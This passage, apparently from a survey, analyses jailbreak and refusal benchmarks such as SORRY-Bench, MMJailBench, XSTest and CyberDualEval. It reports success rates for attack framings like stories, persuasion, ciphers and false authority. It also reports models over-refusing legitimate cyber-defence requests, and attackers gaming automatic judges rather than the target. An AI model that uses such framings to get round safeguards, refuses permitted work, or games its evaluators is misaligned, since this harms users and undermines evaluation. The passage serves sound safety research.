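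Suppose embeddings have three numbers and a batch has two goals, a phishing email at (1, 0, 0) and an insulting message about a religion at (0, 1, 0). Two attacks, one for each goal, use the same satirical frame and have the embeddings (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). Both embeddings have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and their raw diversity is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The projection sets the first two numbers to zero, which leaves (0, 0, 0.6) for both attacks. Their style diversity is therefore 0, which is correct because they use the same frame.

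Now suppose the batch contains only the phishing goal, and the attacks are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their raw diversity is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The projection removes only the first number, which leaves (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6). These are at right angles, so the style diversity is 1. Raw diversity is therefore higher for the first pair of attacks, while style diversity is higher for this pair.

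The second calculation also shows a weakness in the score, which treats anything the batch's goals don't account for as style. If the second number still represents the religious insult, the intent of the attack (0.8, 0.6, 0) has partly changed, but the score counts that change as a new style. Adding the insult to the batch's goals would remove the second number as well, leaving the attack with no style part. An attack's score can therefore depend on which other goals are in the batch.

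### Diversity and success in the jailbreak experiment

Beutel and colleagues trained each type of attacker three times. The table gives averages over ten attempts per goal, with the spread across training runs where the paper reports one. Both diversity scores are average cosine distances, but the second uses only the style parts.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
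|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.42 |
| Goals, trained on single attempts | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| Goals, multi-step training | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 0.86 ± 0.09 |
| Goals, multi-step training with style reward | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.13 |

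The multi-step attacker with the style reward produced far more varied attacks than plain reinforcement learning, with style diversity of 0.48 versus 0.05, but its success rate was 17 percentage points lower. The gain in diversity is much larger than the spread across runs, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain it.

The benefit of the style reward is less certain. Style diversity rose from 0.38 to 0.48, but the runs without the reward varied by 0.14, and three runs are too few to establish whether the reward helped. The two multi-step attackers had almost the same overall diversity. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that results vary considerably between runs and depend on details of the reward.

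The curiosity reward, an earlier method that penalises attacks for resembling recent ones, gave especially unstable success rates. Its attacks also looked fairly uniform to the researchers despite their apparent diversity, so a score of 0.08 can evidently come from differences that a reader would consider minor.

### Success on the assigned goals

An attack counts as successful in the table if OpenAI's moderation tool rates the answer unsafe, whether or not the answer fulfils the assigned goal. When Beutel and colleagues checked the answers against the goals' own criteria, the success rates were far lower: 0 for plain reinforcement learning, 0.01 for the curiosity reward, 0.15 for attackers trained on single attempts and 0.03 for the multi-step attackers.

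The multi-step attackers drew unsafe answers in 79% to 86% of attempts but fulfilled the assigned goal in only about 3%. If a dataset labelled their prompts by assigned goal, it could appear to contain hundreds of intents even if the prompts had drifted towards far fewer. Counting intents accurately would require relabelling the prompts by what they actually request.

The reward helps explain the drift. It averages the moderation score and the criterion score, so an attack that draws a clearly unsafe answer on the wrong subject still earns half of the maximum for success. The researchers found that the attacker often optimized for the moderation score and largely ignored the criterion. In a further experiment, when they rewarded attackers for meeting the criteria but not for staying close to the example attacks, diversity was about as low as with plain reinforcement learning. Rewarding closeness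 to the examples raised diversity much more. This result is tentative because they trained only one attacker per setup in this experiment.

Attackers followed their goals better in the paper's prompt-injection experiment, where the criterion was the only success reward. It was the only one because a general moderation score can't measure whether the target obeyed the hidden instructions. Attackers trained on single attempts fulfilled 32% of their assigned goals, multi-step attackers 42%, and those with the style reward 35%. But these goals were things like including a particular phrase or link, which a model may be more willing to do than give harmful help. A jailbreak experiment with the criterion as the only success reward would show whether the result also holds for harmful requests.

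The prompt-injection results also show how the two diversity scores differ. Overall diversity was between 0.20 and 0.23 for every attacker, including the untrained one. Style diversity ranged from 0.50 for the multi-step attacker to 0.78 for the untrained one, and was 0.62 with the style reward. Training therefore seems to make almost no difference if only overall diversity is measured.

### Does the style score measure style?

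The projection uses example attacks to represent the goals, and these examples have styles of their own, which can distort the style score. In the three-number illustration, suppose the example for the phishing goal is satirical, with the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6) instead of (1, 0, 0). Removing it from the attack (0.8, 0.6, 0) leaves (0.288, 0.6, −0.384). Part of the phishing goal remains, and the satire component is now negative, although the attack contained no satire. If many examples open with the same phrase, the projection will also tend to remove that phrase from the style score. Beutel and colleagues use several templates with different example attacks, which should reduce the problem. Embedding a short, plain statement of each goal would probably reduce it further.

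Drift makes the score harder to trust. An attack that drifts from its assigned goal may have a new subject that the batch's goals don't account for, and the score then counts that subject as style. Only 3% of attempts fulfilled their assigned goals, so this could affect many prompts. Part of the 0.48 may therefore reflect variety of intent, which is useful but isn't what the score is meant to measure.

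Each multi-step attacker also did best on the score that its training rewarded, although the difference in overall diversity was only 0.01. Beutel and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works as intended. The result shows that attackers can learn to raise a particular score, but not that a person would find more tactics in their prompts. The relabelling in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* is a more independent test because its judge played no part in training. For a similar test here, people or a new judge could label the tactic in each attack without seeing which attacker wrote it. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *CoFiBreak* that raw similarity between attack prompts mostly reflects whether they share an intent, so they also remove the intent from embeddings before rewarding variety.

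All of these generators also rely on automatic judges, so an attacker can earn rewards by exploiting a judge's mistakes instead of the target's weaknesses. Samvelyan and colleagues found signs of such mistakes when they applied Rainbow Teaming to cybersecurity. The automatic evaluation rated every prompt successful against four target models, but human experts accepted 80% to 94% of them, depending on the model.

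## Benchmarks that combine each harmful request with several phrasings

Automatic generators usually change the request and the phrasing together, whereas a benchmark that combines each request with several phrasings can separate their effects. It can also show whether a phrasing's effect depends on the request, which statisticians call an interaction.

Suppose a tester tries two requests on two hypothetical models. One request is for the phishing email and the other is for a message insulting a colleague's religion. Each appears in plain wording and inside a story, with these success rates:

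| Request | First model, plain | First model, story | Second model, plain | Second model, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 30% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Insulting message | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

Both models have a pooled success rate of 30%. They also have the same averages by request (40% for the phishing email and 20% for the insult) and by phrasing (20% for plain wording and 40% for stories). But on the first model, the story raises the success rate of each request by 20 points, while on the second it raises the phishing request's rate by 40 points and leaves the insult's unchanged. Neither the pooled rate nor the averages show the second model's specific weakness to phishing requests told as stories.

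A test that doesn't combine every request with every phrasing could be even more misleading. If it included only the story version of the phishing request and the plain version of the insult, the first model's rates would be 50% and 10%. As with Rainbow Teaming's grid, the tester could not tell how much of the 40-point difference came from the request rather than the phrasing.

### SORRY-Bench: 440 requests in 20 variants

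Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built an early benchmark of this kind, *SORRY-Bench*. They merged the hazard lists of ten earlier datasets into 44 categories and had GPT-4 sort the datasets' prompts into them. Self-harm had about a third as many prompts as fraud. To correct such imbalances, they assembled ten requests, many of them new, for each category and worded all 440 as direct instructions.

The benchmark also includes 20 variants of each request, which add 8,800 prompts: six writing styles (such as slang and misspellings), five persuasion techniques, four encodings and five translations. A small language model, fine-tuned on human labels, classified each answer by whether it gave substantial help, even if it also contained a warning. The fulfilment rate is the share of answers that gave such help.

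The researchers tested 56 models on the 440 plain requests. On average, the models fulfilled requests involving harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes least often, at rates of 9% to 11%. Most models readily gave legal advice, but Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every such request. Some of these differences reflect developers' policies more than weak safeguards, so a high rate in one category is not always a failure by the developer's own standards. For example, GPT-4o mostly answered requests for advice on adult topics but refused all requests for explicit sexual content, in line with OpenAI's published rules at the time.

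Xie and colleagues ran the variants on only eight models because of the computation required. The table shows three of those models. The first column of figures is the fulfilment rate for plain requests, and the others are changes from that rate in percentage points.

| Model | Plain | Slang | Technical terms | Logical appeal | Caesar cipher | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +12 | +19 | +60 | +16 | −4 |
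| Gemma-7b | 18% | −4 | +17 | +67 | −18 | +55 |
| Mistral-7b | 67% | −11 | +16 | +13 | −67 | −58 |

Technical terms raised the rate on all eight models, and persuasion raised it in 39 of the 40 combinations of technique and model. The effects of slang, encoding and translation depended much more on the model. Translating requests into Malayalam, for example, made Gemma far more likely to help and Mistral far less likely.

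Most of the models couldn't decode the encoded requests and often answered with nonsense, which the benchmark counts as refusal. Mistral's low rates of harmful help for ciphers and Malayalam are therefore not evidence of better safeguards. GPT-4o could decode the Caesar cipher and gave more harmful help as a result. A more capable version of Mistral might do the same.

These models are now old, so their exact rates are mainly of historical interest. The results for variants are also averages over all 440 requests, so they cannot show whether a phrasing works better on some topics than on others.

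*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) provides evidence that the effect of an attack depends on the topic. Before the attacks, the share of unsafe answers was 1.56% for violent crimes and 20.31% for sexual content. With the attacks, every hazard category had a rate between 14.78% and 22.66%. The rate for violent crimes rose by 15.11 percentage points, while the rate for sexual content could have risen by at most 2.35. A test with only plain prompts would have greatly understated how often violent-crime requests got unsafe answers under attack. These rates are for broad topics, however, and the effect could vary considerably between requests within a topic.

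### How a system prompt changes the results

Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, used 19 of SORRY-Bench's variants to test a method for making refusals more supportive, for example by directing a user to a crisis line. They tested Qwen3.5-27B with no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), with a generic one telling it to be a helpful assistant, and with a long one describing supportive refusals. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model on about 7,000 harmful prompts paired with supportive refusals. This training data included 37 of SORRY-Bench's plain requests, so they removed those requests and their variants from the test, leaving 403 plain requests.

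| System prompt | Plain requests | Average over 19 variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 25.4% |
| Generic | 13.2% | 25.4% |
| Supportive refusals | 13.6% | 19.0% |

The two system prompts look almost equally good on plain requests. On the variants, the generic prompt makes no difference on average, while the supportive one lowers the fulfilment rate by 6.4 points. A tester who used only plain requests would have missed the supportive prompt's advantage.

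Persuasion was still the most successful family of variants. With no system prompt, logical appeals got harmful help in 59.3% of cases, compared with 21.8% for slang and 4.7% for the Caesar cipher. Role play succeeded in 16.1% of cases, slightly less often than plain wording. The average of 25.4% depends heavily on the mix of variants. The five persuasion techniques average 45.2%, so a benchmark with more of them would make the same model look less safe.

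The fine-tuned copy's rate was almost zero on both plain requests and variants. But it refused only 17% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, another test set, compared with 59% for the original model. Rewording the same 403 requests in 19 ways evidently didn't show how the model would respond to different requests.

### MMJailBench: requests, framings and images

MMJailBench has fewer phrasings than SORRY-Bench but also varies the accompanying image. Wang and colleagues drew its harmful intents from earlier benchmarks and AI companies' policies. They used embeddings to find near-duplicates, reviewed those by hand, and kept 272 intents in nine domains. Each of the six framings is a single template with a slot for the intent.

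The five image contexts are a danger, a work scene, a professional role, an identity credential and an authorisation document. The instruction appears either as text or as a picture of text. The researchers ran all 16,320 combinations on each of 16 models and had GPT-5 score the 261,120 answers for harm.

In a check against human experts, the success rate based on GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by only 0.3 points. But GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and it had the lowest success rate, at about 2%, while GLM-4.6V had the highest, at about 78%. Language models can favour their own answers when judging, so it would be useful to have a second judge score GPT-5's answers.

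Averaged over the 16 models, the success rates were 57% for cyber abuse, 56% for economic harm, 52% each for privacy and deception, 47% for illegal goods and services, 42% for hate, 39% for violence, 35% for regulated advice and 27% for sexual content. Rates also differed widely within some domains. In regulated advice, for example, the rate was 42% for risky financial advice but 27% for medical and legal advice.

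The effect of the domain also depends on the model. Violence prompts did almost as well as cyber abuse prompts on GLM-4.1V-9B (80% against 81%), but less than half as well on Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite (33% against 68%).

The gap between framings is wider. The next table gives averages over all 16 models and the rates for three of them.

| Framing | Average of 16 models | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
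|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 64.4% | 88.4% | 54.9% | 10.0% |
| Structured | 60.0% | 57.1% | 47.2% | 32.1% |
| Academic | 57.3% | 74.4% | 35.6% | 5.4% |
| Code | 37.4% | 37.1% | 40.7% | 2.5% |
| Safety-paradox | 31.7% | 43.1% | 19.6% | 3.3% |
| System | 23.0% | 0.1% | 50.5% | 0.0% |

On average, story framing succeeded 41 points more often than system framing, which gives the model a system identity to adopt. Each request appears in every framing, so easier requests can't explain the gap. However, the benchmark has only one template per framing, so the gap could be due to the particular templates used. A different story template might do much better or worse.

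The image contexts made less difference, with averages from 43% for dangerous scenes to 48% for authorisation documents. In a separate comparison, the rate without an image was 35%, and blank or irrelevant images raised it by at most about 2 points. The content of the image therefore seems to matter more than its presence.

Instructions in text succeeded in 50.7% of cases, against 40.6% for pictures of text. Some of this gap arose because models misread the pictures or misunderstood the task. Unlike SORRY-Bench, Wang and colleagues recorded these cases separately. When they excluded them, the rates were 50.9% and 42.3%, so the gap shrank only slightly. The gap depended far more on the model than on the topic. It ranged from less than 1 point to more than 50 across models, but stayed between 6 and 12 points in all 18 subcategories of harm.

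### Does framing cause the largest variation?

Wang and colleagues conclude that framing is the dominant source of variation in their results, but their figures for each model seem to contradict this. They measure the variation due to each factor by its range, the difference between its highest and lowest success rates. The range is larger across intents than across framings on all but two of the 16 models (InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B). On Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, for example, it is 95 points across intents and 80 across framings.

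These ranges don't settle the question either. There are 272 intents and only six framings, and a larger set is more likely to include an unusually high or low rate. Each intent's rate also comes from only 60 cases per model (6 framings × 5 images × 2 carriers), compared with 2,720 for each framing, so it varies more by chance. Even if every case had an independent 50% chance of success, the intents' rates would typically span about 37 points and the framings' rates about 2.

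Chance alone does not explain the intent ranges, which are between 55 and 95 points on every model except GPT-5. But subtracting 37 from each range would not give a fair comparison with framing. The standard deviation is a better measure because it depends on how far all the rates are from their average, while the range depends only on the highest and lowest rates.

In the averages over 16 models, the standard deviation is 15.7 points across framings and 9.1 points across domains, with larger domains given more weight. The variances are about 245 and 82, so framing accounts for roughly three times as much variation as broad topic in this benchmark. This supports part of the researchers' claim.

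The paper doesn't give success rates for individual intents, so the variance across intents can't be calculated directly. It equals the variance across domains plus the average variance within them. The variance is about 245 for framing and 82 across domains, so intent would match framing if the variance within domains averaged about 163, a standard deviation of about 13 points. That seems quite possible, given the large ranges on most individual models. The published results therefore show that framing matters more than domain, image context or carrier, but not that it matters more than intent.

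The comparison also depends on which templates the benchmark includes. Without the system template, the gap between the highest and lowest averages would shrink from 41 points to 33. Adding an encoding that most models could not read might widen it again. The benchmark can measure variation among its six templates, but they are not a random sample of the ways people phrase harmful requests.

### What an analysis of variance would add

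An analysis of variance divides the variation in success rates into a part for each factor and a part for each interaction. It predicts each rate from the averages, and the interaction is the difference between the predicted and actual rates. For the second hypothetical model at the start of this section, the overall average is 30%, and phishing requests and story versions each average 10 points above it. The predicted rate for a phishing request in a story is therefore 30 + 10 + 10 = 50%. The actual rate is 60%, so the interaction is 10 points.

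Each of the other three cells is also 10 points above or below its prediction. Squaring the effects and adding them over the four cells gives 400 for the request, 400 for the phrasing and 400 for the interaction, so each accounts for a third of the variation. On the first model, every prediction is right, so the request and the phrasing each account for half of the variation and the interaction accounts for none.

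MMJailBench reports a success rate for each of 16 models under each of six framings, 96 rates in all. Differences between models account for about 50% of the variation among these rates. Framing effects common to all the models account for 27%, and framing effects that change from model to model (the interaction) account for 22%. Story framing was the most successful on eight models, structured framing on five and academic framing on three. A developer who tested only story framing, which has the highest average, would miss the most successful framing for the other eight models.

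The interaction between intent and framing would be more useful for designing datasets. If it is small, a developer can test each framing on a few intents and predict the results for the others fairly well. Otherwise, the dataset needs many more of the possible combinations, because a story frame that works for a phishing email may fail for a fake invoice. MMJailBench has ten cases for each pairing of intent and framing on each model, so Wang and colleagues could estimate the interaction from their existing data.

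Not every interaction could be distinguished from chance, because each model answered each exact combination only once. Asking some questions several times would show how much a model's answers to the same question vary. A smaller version of the benchmark, with 1,500 cases, closely reproduces the full version's average rates, but it has only five or six cases per intent, too few to study how intent and framing interact.

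*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyses 60,112 safety outcomes from combinations of models, benchmarks and scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work on a task. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark was 3.2 times as large as the average effect of the scaffold. A scaffold could make a difference on one benchmark and not on another, even though the average alone would have suggested that scaffolds hardly matter.

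The estimated size of an interaction can be unreliable, especially when some results are missing. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) studies how quickly a monitor detects changes in the prompts that reach a safety classifier. The interaction between classifier and type of change accounted for 26% of the variation with five repetitions of each combination, and 19% with 20 repetitions. When the researchers filled in estimates for 106 excluded results, most of them from one kind of attack, the share fell to 2% or 3%. Researchers face a similar choice in refusal benchmarks when a model cannot read a prompt. SORRY-Bench counts these cases as refusals, which could make the interaction between model and phrasing look larger than excluding them would.

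An interaction can appear on one scale and not on another. The first hypothetical model has no interaction in percentage points, because the story adds 20 points to both requests. But the story multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2.3 for the phishing email and by 3.9 for the insult. Odds are often the better scale for a yes-or-no outcome, because a request that already succeeds 90% of the time can't gain 20 points.

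Some of the results above hold on either scale. In SORRY-Bench, a logical appeal multiplied the odds of harmful help by about 21 on GPT-4o and by only 2 on Mistral, so Mistral's higher starting point does not fully explain the difference. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the attacks multiplied the odds by about 13 for violent crimes and hardly changed them for sexual content.

Logistic regression can test whether a framing changes the odds of a successful attack by the same factor for every intent. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applies this kind of test to 6,830 attempts to attack 13 models by hiding instructions in one of two places. A regression that let the effect of the place vary between models fitted much better than one that assumed the same effect on every model. The test statistic was 1,036, when chance alone would give about 12.

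### Attack type, risk category and setting in JailBound

Wu and colleagues label JailBound's tests by attack type, risk category and setting, so the benchmark could in principle show whether a false claim of authority works better in healthcare than in finance.

Wu and colleagues tested 169 of the 1,080 possible combinations of 9 attack types, 12 risk categories and 10 settings. Each combination has its own pool of seed intents, so the benchmark does not pair every seed intent with every attack type, and easier requests could explain part of any difference between attack types. A stricter test would use the same seed intents with several attack types in each setting.

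The paper gives success rates for seven of the nine attack types, but not for individual risk categories or settings. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the generated prompts succeeded least often when they split the request into fragments (16.7%) and most often when they combined several tactics (42.9%). Most evaluations used one prompt for each of the 169 combinations, or about 19 per attack type on average, so one more success would raise a type's rate by around 5 points.

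The seven rates are also hard to reconcile with the overall results, so the ranking of attack types is tentative. Before Wu and colleagues optimised the prompts for attack success, all seven rates were above the benchmark's overall rate of 16.4%. Afterwards, they were between 39.9% and 58.6%, well below the overall rate of 71.6%. For both sets of figures to describe the same prompts, the two missing types would have to be among the least successful before optimisation and the most successful afterwards.

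Wu and colleagues also report risk coverage, the share of risk categories with at least one successful attack. Attacks on Zephyr-7B had an average success rate of 44.8% and coverage of 83.5%, while attacks on OpenChat-3.5 had an average success rate of 67.6% and coverage of 39.4%. They conclude that OpenChat's failures are more frequent but limited to fewer kinds of harm.

This conclusion depends on how the attacks are spread over the categories. If about two-thirds of the attacks on OpenChat succeeded, the categories with successes must contain at least two-thirds of all the attacks, although they are only 39.4% of the categories. The other categories must have far fewer attacks on average, and so fewer chances for one to succeed. Testing the same number of prompts in every category would show whether OpenChat resists those kinds of harm.

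## Comparisons of harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

A test made up only of harmful requests can't show whether a model refuses because of the topic or the intent. Suppose one model refuses every request that mentions phishing, and another refuses only requests for a usable phishing email. If a tester asks each model for 100 usable phishing emails, both refuse every time. To tell the models apart, the tester has to add legitimate requests on the same topic, such as how to recognise a phishing email, which only the first model would refuse.

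Matched prompts make this comparison systematic by pairing each harmful request with a legitimate one on the same subject and in similar wording. Neither topic nor vocabulary can then easily explain a difference in the model's responses. The paired requests can differ in intent, as when one user wants a phishing email and another wants to recognise one, or only in purpose, as when a criminal and a security trainer both want the email. Differences of intent are easier to test because they are usually visible in the text.

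*Safety for Whom?* (2026) creates pairs of this kind automatically to train models. A generator writes two prompts on the same topic, one asking for factual, historical or explanatory information and the other for something like propaganda, incitement or targeted manipulation. The target mix is 40% clear cases for refusal, 40% borderline cases and 20% mixed cases. Borderline cases matter because a model could respond correctly to the clear ones with only a rough estimate of the user's intent.

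Results for matched prompts are most informative when reported pair by pair. A model that refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and answers 80 of their 100 legitimate partners may have handled anywhere from 60 to 80 pairs correctly. If it handled only 60 correctly, it refused both prompts in 20 pairs and answered both in another 20, which suggests that it was responding to something the paired prompts share.

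### XSTest

Most later work on this problem refers to *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test set with 250 safe prompts that use vocabulary typical of unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types. It also has 200 unsafe contrasts, made by small edits to the safe prompts. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) becomes one about how to kill a person. There are fewer contrasts than safe prompts because, in the four types about discrimination and privacy, each unsafe prompt is the contrast for two safe ones.

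Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters. An early version of Mistral-7B refused almost none, but it also complied with even the most unsafe contrast prompts, so its low refusal rate doesn't show that it could tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues attribute the unnecessary refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to certain words.

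Many XSTest pairs change the topic as well as the intent. Asking how to kill a process instead of a person moves the topic from violence to computing, so this pair tests whether a model understands an ambiguous word. But a question about what armed robbery is stays on the topic of robbery and asks for a definition instead of help committing one. Llama 2 fully refused 28% of the prompts with ambiguous words, 40% of the definitions and 96% of the prompts set in safe contexts such as video games. These rates are more informative than the total, although a single prompt can change the rate for its type by 4 points.

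Recent guard models make far fewer mistakes on XSTest. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, compare several, including their own LR-Guard and its predecessor, ARBITER. ARBITER writes out the most plausible safe and unsafe readings of a prompt before choosing between them, and LR-Guard learns to make the same comparison without writing it out. The rates for safe prompts in the last two rows are calculated from the published precision and recall.

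| Guard model | Safe prompts labelled unsafe | Unsafe prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| LR-Guard | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| ARBITER | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 3.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 6.8% | 22.5% |

Llama Guard 3 does best on the safe prompts but misses a fifth of the unsafe ones. LR-Guard and ARBITER are too close to rank, since they differ by two safe prompts and three unsafe ones. These figures cannot be compared directly with the refusal rates from 2023, because a guard model only labels a prompt, while a chatbot has to answer it. XSTest has also been public for years, so newer models may have seen its prompts in training.

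A few of the remaining errors may be disagreements about the labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes such disagreements mainly to prompts that are safe but sensitive, including privacy questions where it is unclear whether the information is public.

### Requests from cyber defenders

The cyber-defence conversations in *Defensive Refusal Bias* are closer to real work than XSTest's short, invented questions, because they come from student teams defending live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure and 34.3% of requests for help analysing malware, but none for help analysing logs.

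These refusal rates are probably overestimates. The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases and counted vague guidance as a refusal. In a sample of 200 responses, this method found refusals in 50%, while human annotators found them in 35%. The three models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

Stating a legitimate purpose didn't help the students. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, against 11.6% of the others. The researchers suggest that models may associate such statements with jailbreaks, which often include false claims of authority. When they reworded requests to remove the statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, they appear to have reworded only requests that a model had already refused. If so, the rate could only fall, and some of the drop could be chance. Resending the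 refused requests unchanged would show how much of the drop was due to chance.

The researchers also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A classifier that used embeddings scored 0.827, while one that used only alarming keywords and statements of authorisation scored 0.572.

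Requests with words such as "exploit" were refused much more often than those without them (30.5% against 11.2%), but keywords still scored low as a predictor because these words were rare. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of the requests contained one. Those requests account for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals, so a classifier that looks for the words would miss most refusals.

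The high score for embeddings is harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that models refuse requests close in meaning to harmful ones, but embeddings can reflect topic, task and style as well as intent, and a classifier could use any of these. The data also contain no malicious requests, so they cannot show whether the models would have treated an attacker differently from a defender.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 430 tasks, each built on a known software vulnerability. For every vulnerability, a model receives separate requests to explain the flaw, to demonstrate that it is real, and to turn it into a working attack, so the intent changes while the topic stays the same.

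Explanations always count as safe and working attacks as risky. Demonstrations can be either, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4 by how much of an attacker's work it would do, and levels 3 and 4 count as risky in the main analysis. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, so they would have had perfect scores on a test with only risky requests, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The other two closed models complied with some risky requests and were poor at telling low-risk demonstrations from high-risk ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything.

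The ratings are uncertain near the boundary. Two experts gave a demonstration the same level only 52.5% of the time, although they agreed on whether it was safe or risky in 82.4% of comparisons. An experiment by Saebo and colleagues supports the general order of the levels. A level 4 demonstration raised a model's successful attacks from 15 to 26 out of 27, while a level 3 demonstration raised them only from 14 to 17 out of 24. A second model also improved at both levels.

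### Request-twins and a severity ladder

Matched pairs can also help explain what happens inside a model when it refuses. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses "request-twins", pairs of requests that have similar wording but should get opposite responses. In one illustrative pair, a user asks for help embezzling from an employer in one request and handling the employer's funds honestly in the other.

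A related design is a ladder of five increasingly harmful requests. The example in the paper starts with planning a monthly budget and moving money between one's own accounts to avoid a fee. It continues with keeping cash deposits below a reporting threshold and hiding business income from the tax authority, and ends with laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. Besides showing whether a model treats requests differently, as a pair does, a ladder can show where the model starts to refuse.

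OLMo-3-7B's refusal rate barely depended on severity, and it refused only about 17% of the most severe requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused nine of ten harmful requests. The samples are small, and 17% could be just one refusal in six, but the difference between the models is large.

To find out what each model's refusals depend on, Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of its internal activity from one request in a pair to the other and measured how the signals for refusal and moral judgement changed. On OLMo, copying only the part associated with moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but 24% of the effect on refusal, which seemed to depend mainly on a narrower signal of harm. For Llama, the figures were 79% and 85%. A model may therefore represent a moral difference between two requests without using it to decide whether to refuse. The size of the gap on OLMo is uncertain,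 because the study used only 42 pairs and the margin of error for a closely related comparison includes zero.

The ladder doesn't hold the topic entirely fixed. Budgeting is ordinary household finance, whereas money laundering has its own entry on many hazard lists, so a model could order the requests partly by topic. A stricter ladder would keep every request about money laundering, starting with a question about how banks detect it.

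### Why the results differ

XSTest and the defenders' requests suggest that models refuse because of wording, but other evidence suggests that they respond mainly to harm. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that a small model's refusals followed harmful meaning far more than alarming words, although it refused 59% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, compared with 8% of ordinary ones. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of prompts. A model can refuse nearly every harmful request, however it is worded, and still make mistakes on harmless requests that contain alarming words. A study that uses only legitimate requests can measure those mistakes, but not whether the model refuses harmful requests regardless of wording.

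The model matters too. Llama and OLMo differed widely on similar requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the defenders' requests three times as often as Llama-3.3-70B did. The domain probably also matters. The context usually makes clear what "kill" means in an XSTest prompt, but a defender and an attacker may need the same facts about the same piece of malware. Because the studies used different models from different years, it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from each cause. Running the same models on matched pairs from several domains would help to separate them.

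### When the text doesn't show the purpose

Users with different purposes may write the same prompt. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs a single query with a benign scenario and a malicious one. For instance, an employer and a blackmailer could both ask how to check someone's academic record. A model that receives only the query has no basis for answering one user and refusing the other.

*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) makes the same point about hidden intent. When the researchers asked people about an ambiguous request related to cyberattacks, 34.7% leaned towards refusing it and 42.1% were neutral or unsure. A label such as "malicious" on such a request is often a guess about an imagined user. These guesses can affect later systems because developers also train guard models on stated intents, as in *Paved with True Intents* (2026).

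Users can lie about their purpose, but a model that distrusts every stated purpose will refuse honest users such as the student defenders. The purpose a model assumes can decide whether it answers. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument that a request was harmful into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, the model refused seven out of seven harmless requests. Inserting an argument that a request was legitimate led it to answer six of ten harmful requests that it had previously refused.

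*Let Them Down Easy!* labels a request as ambiguous when both a benign and a malicious reading are reasonable. A tester can then grade the answer under both readings. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) classes an answer as unsafe if it would help a user with the harmful aim, even if it includes warnings, and as an over-refusal if it withholds help that the benign reading calls for. An appropriate answer helps with the benign reading or asks the user to clarify.

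A model can more easily help with a legitimate request without helping with a harmful one when the two call for different answers. Someone who asks how a type of malware spreads can get an explanation that is useful for defence but too general for an attack. This is harder with a request for a phishing email, because a security trainer and a criminal want the same text. The model could ask what the email is for, but the criminal could claim to be a trainer.

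Another option is to judge a request by what a successful answer would enable, without guessing who is asking. Saebo and colleagues do this with their four levels. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that refusing by topic is inadequate for cybersecurity, and proposes assessing each request on several dimensions of its value for attack and defence. Developers would still need to decide how much risk to accept, and some honest users would be refused. But experts can examine the likely result of an answer, which they usually can't do with a user's motives.

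### Requests that are dangerous in themselves

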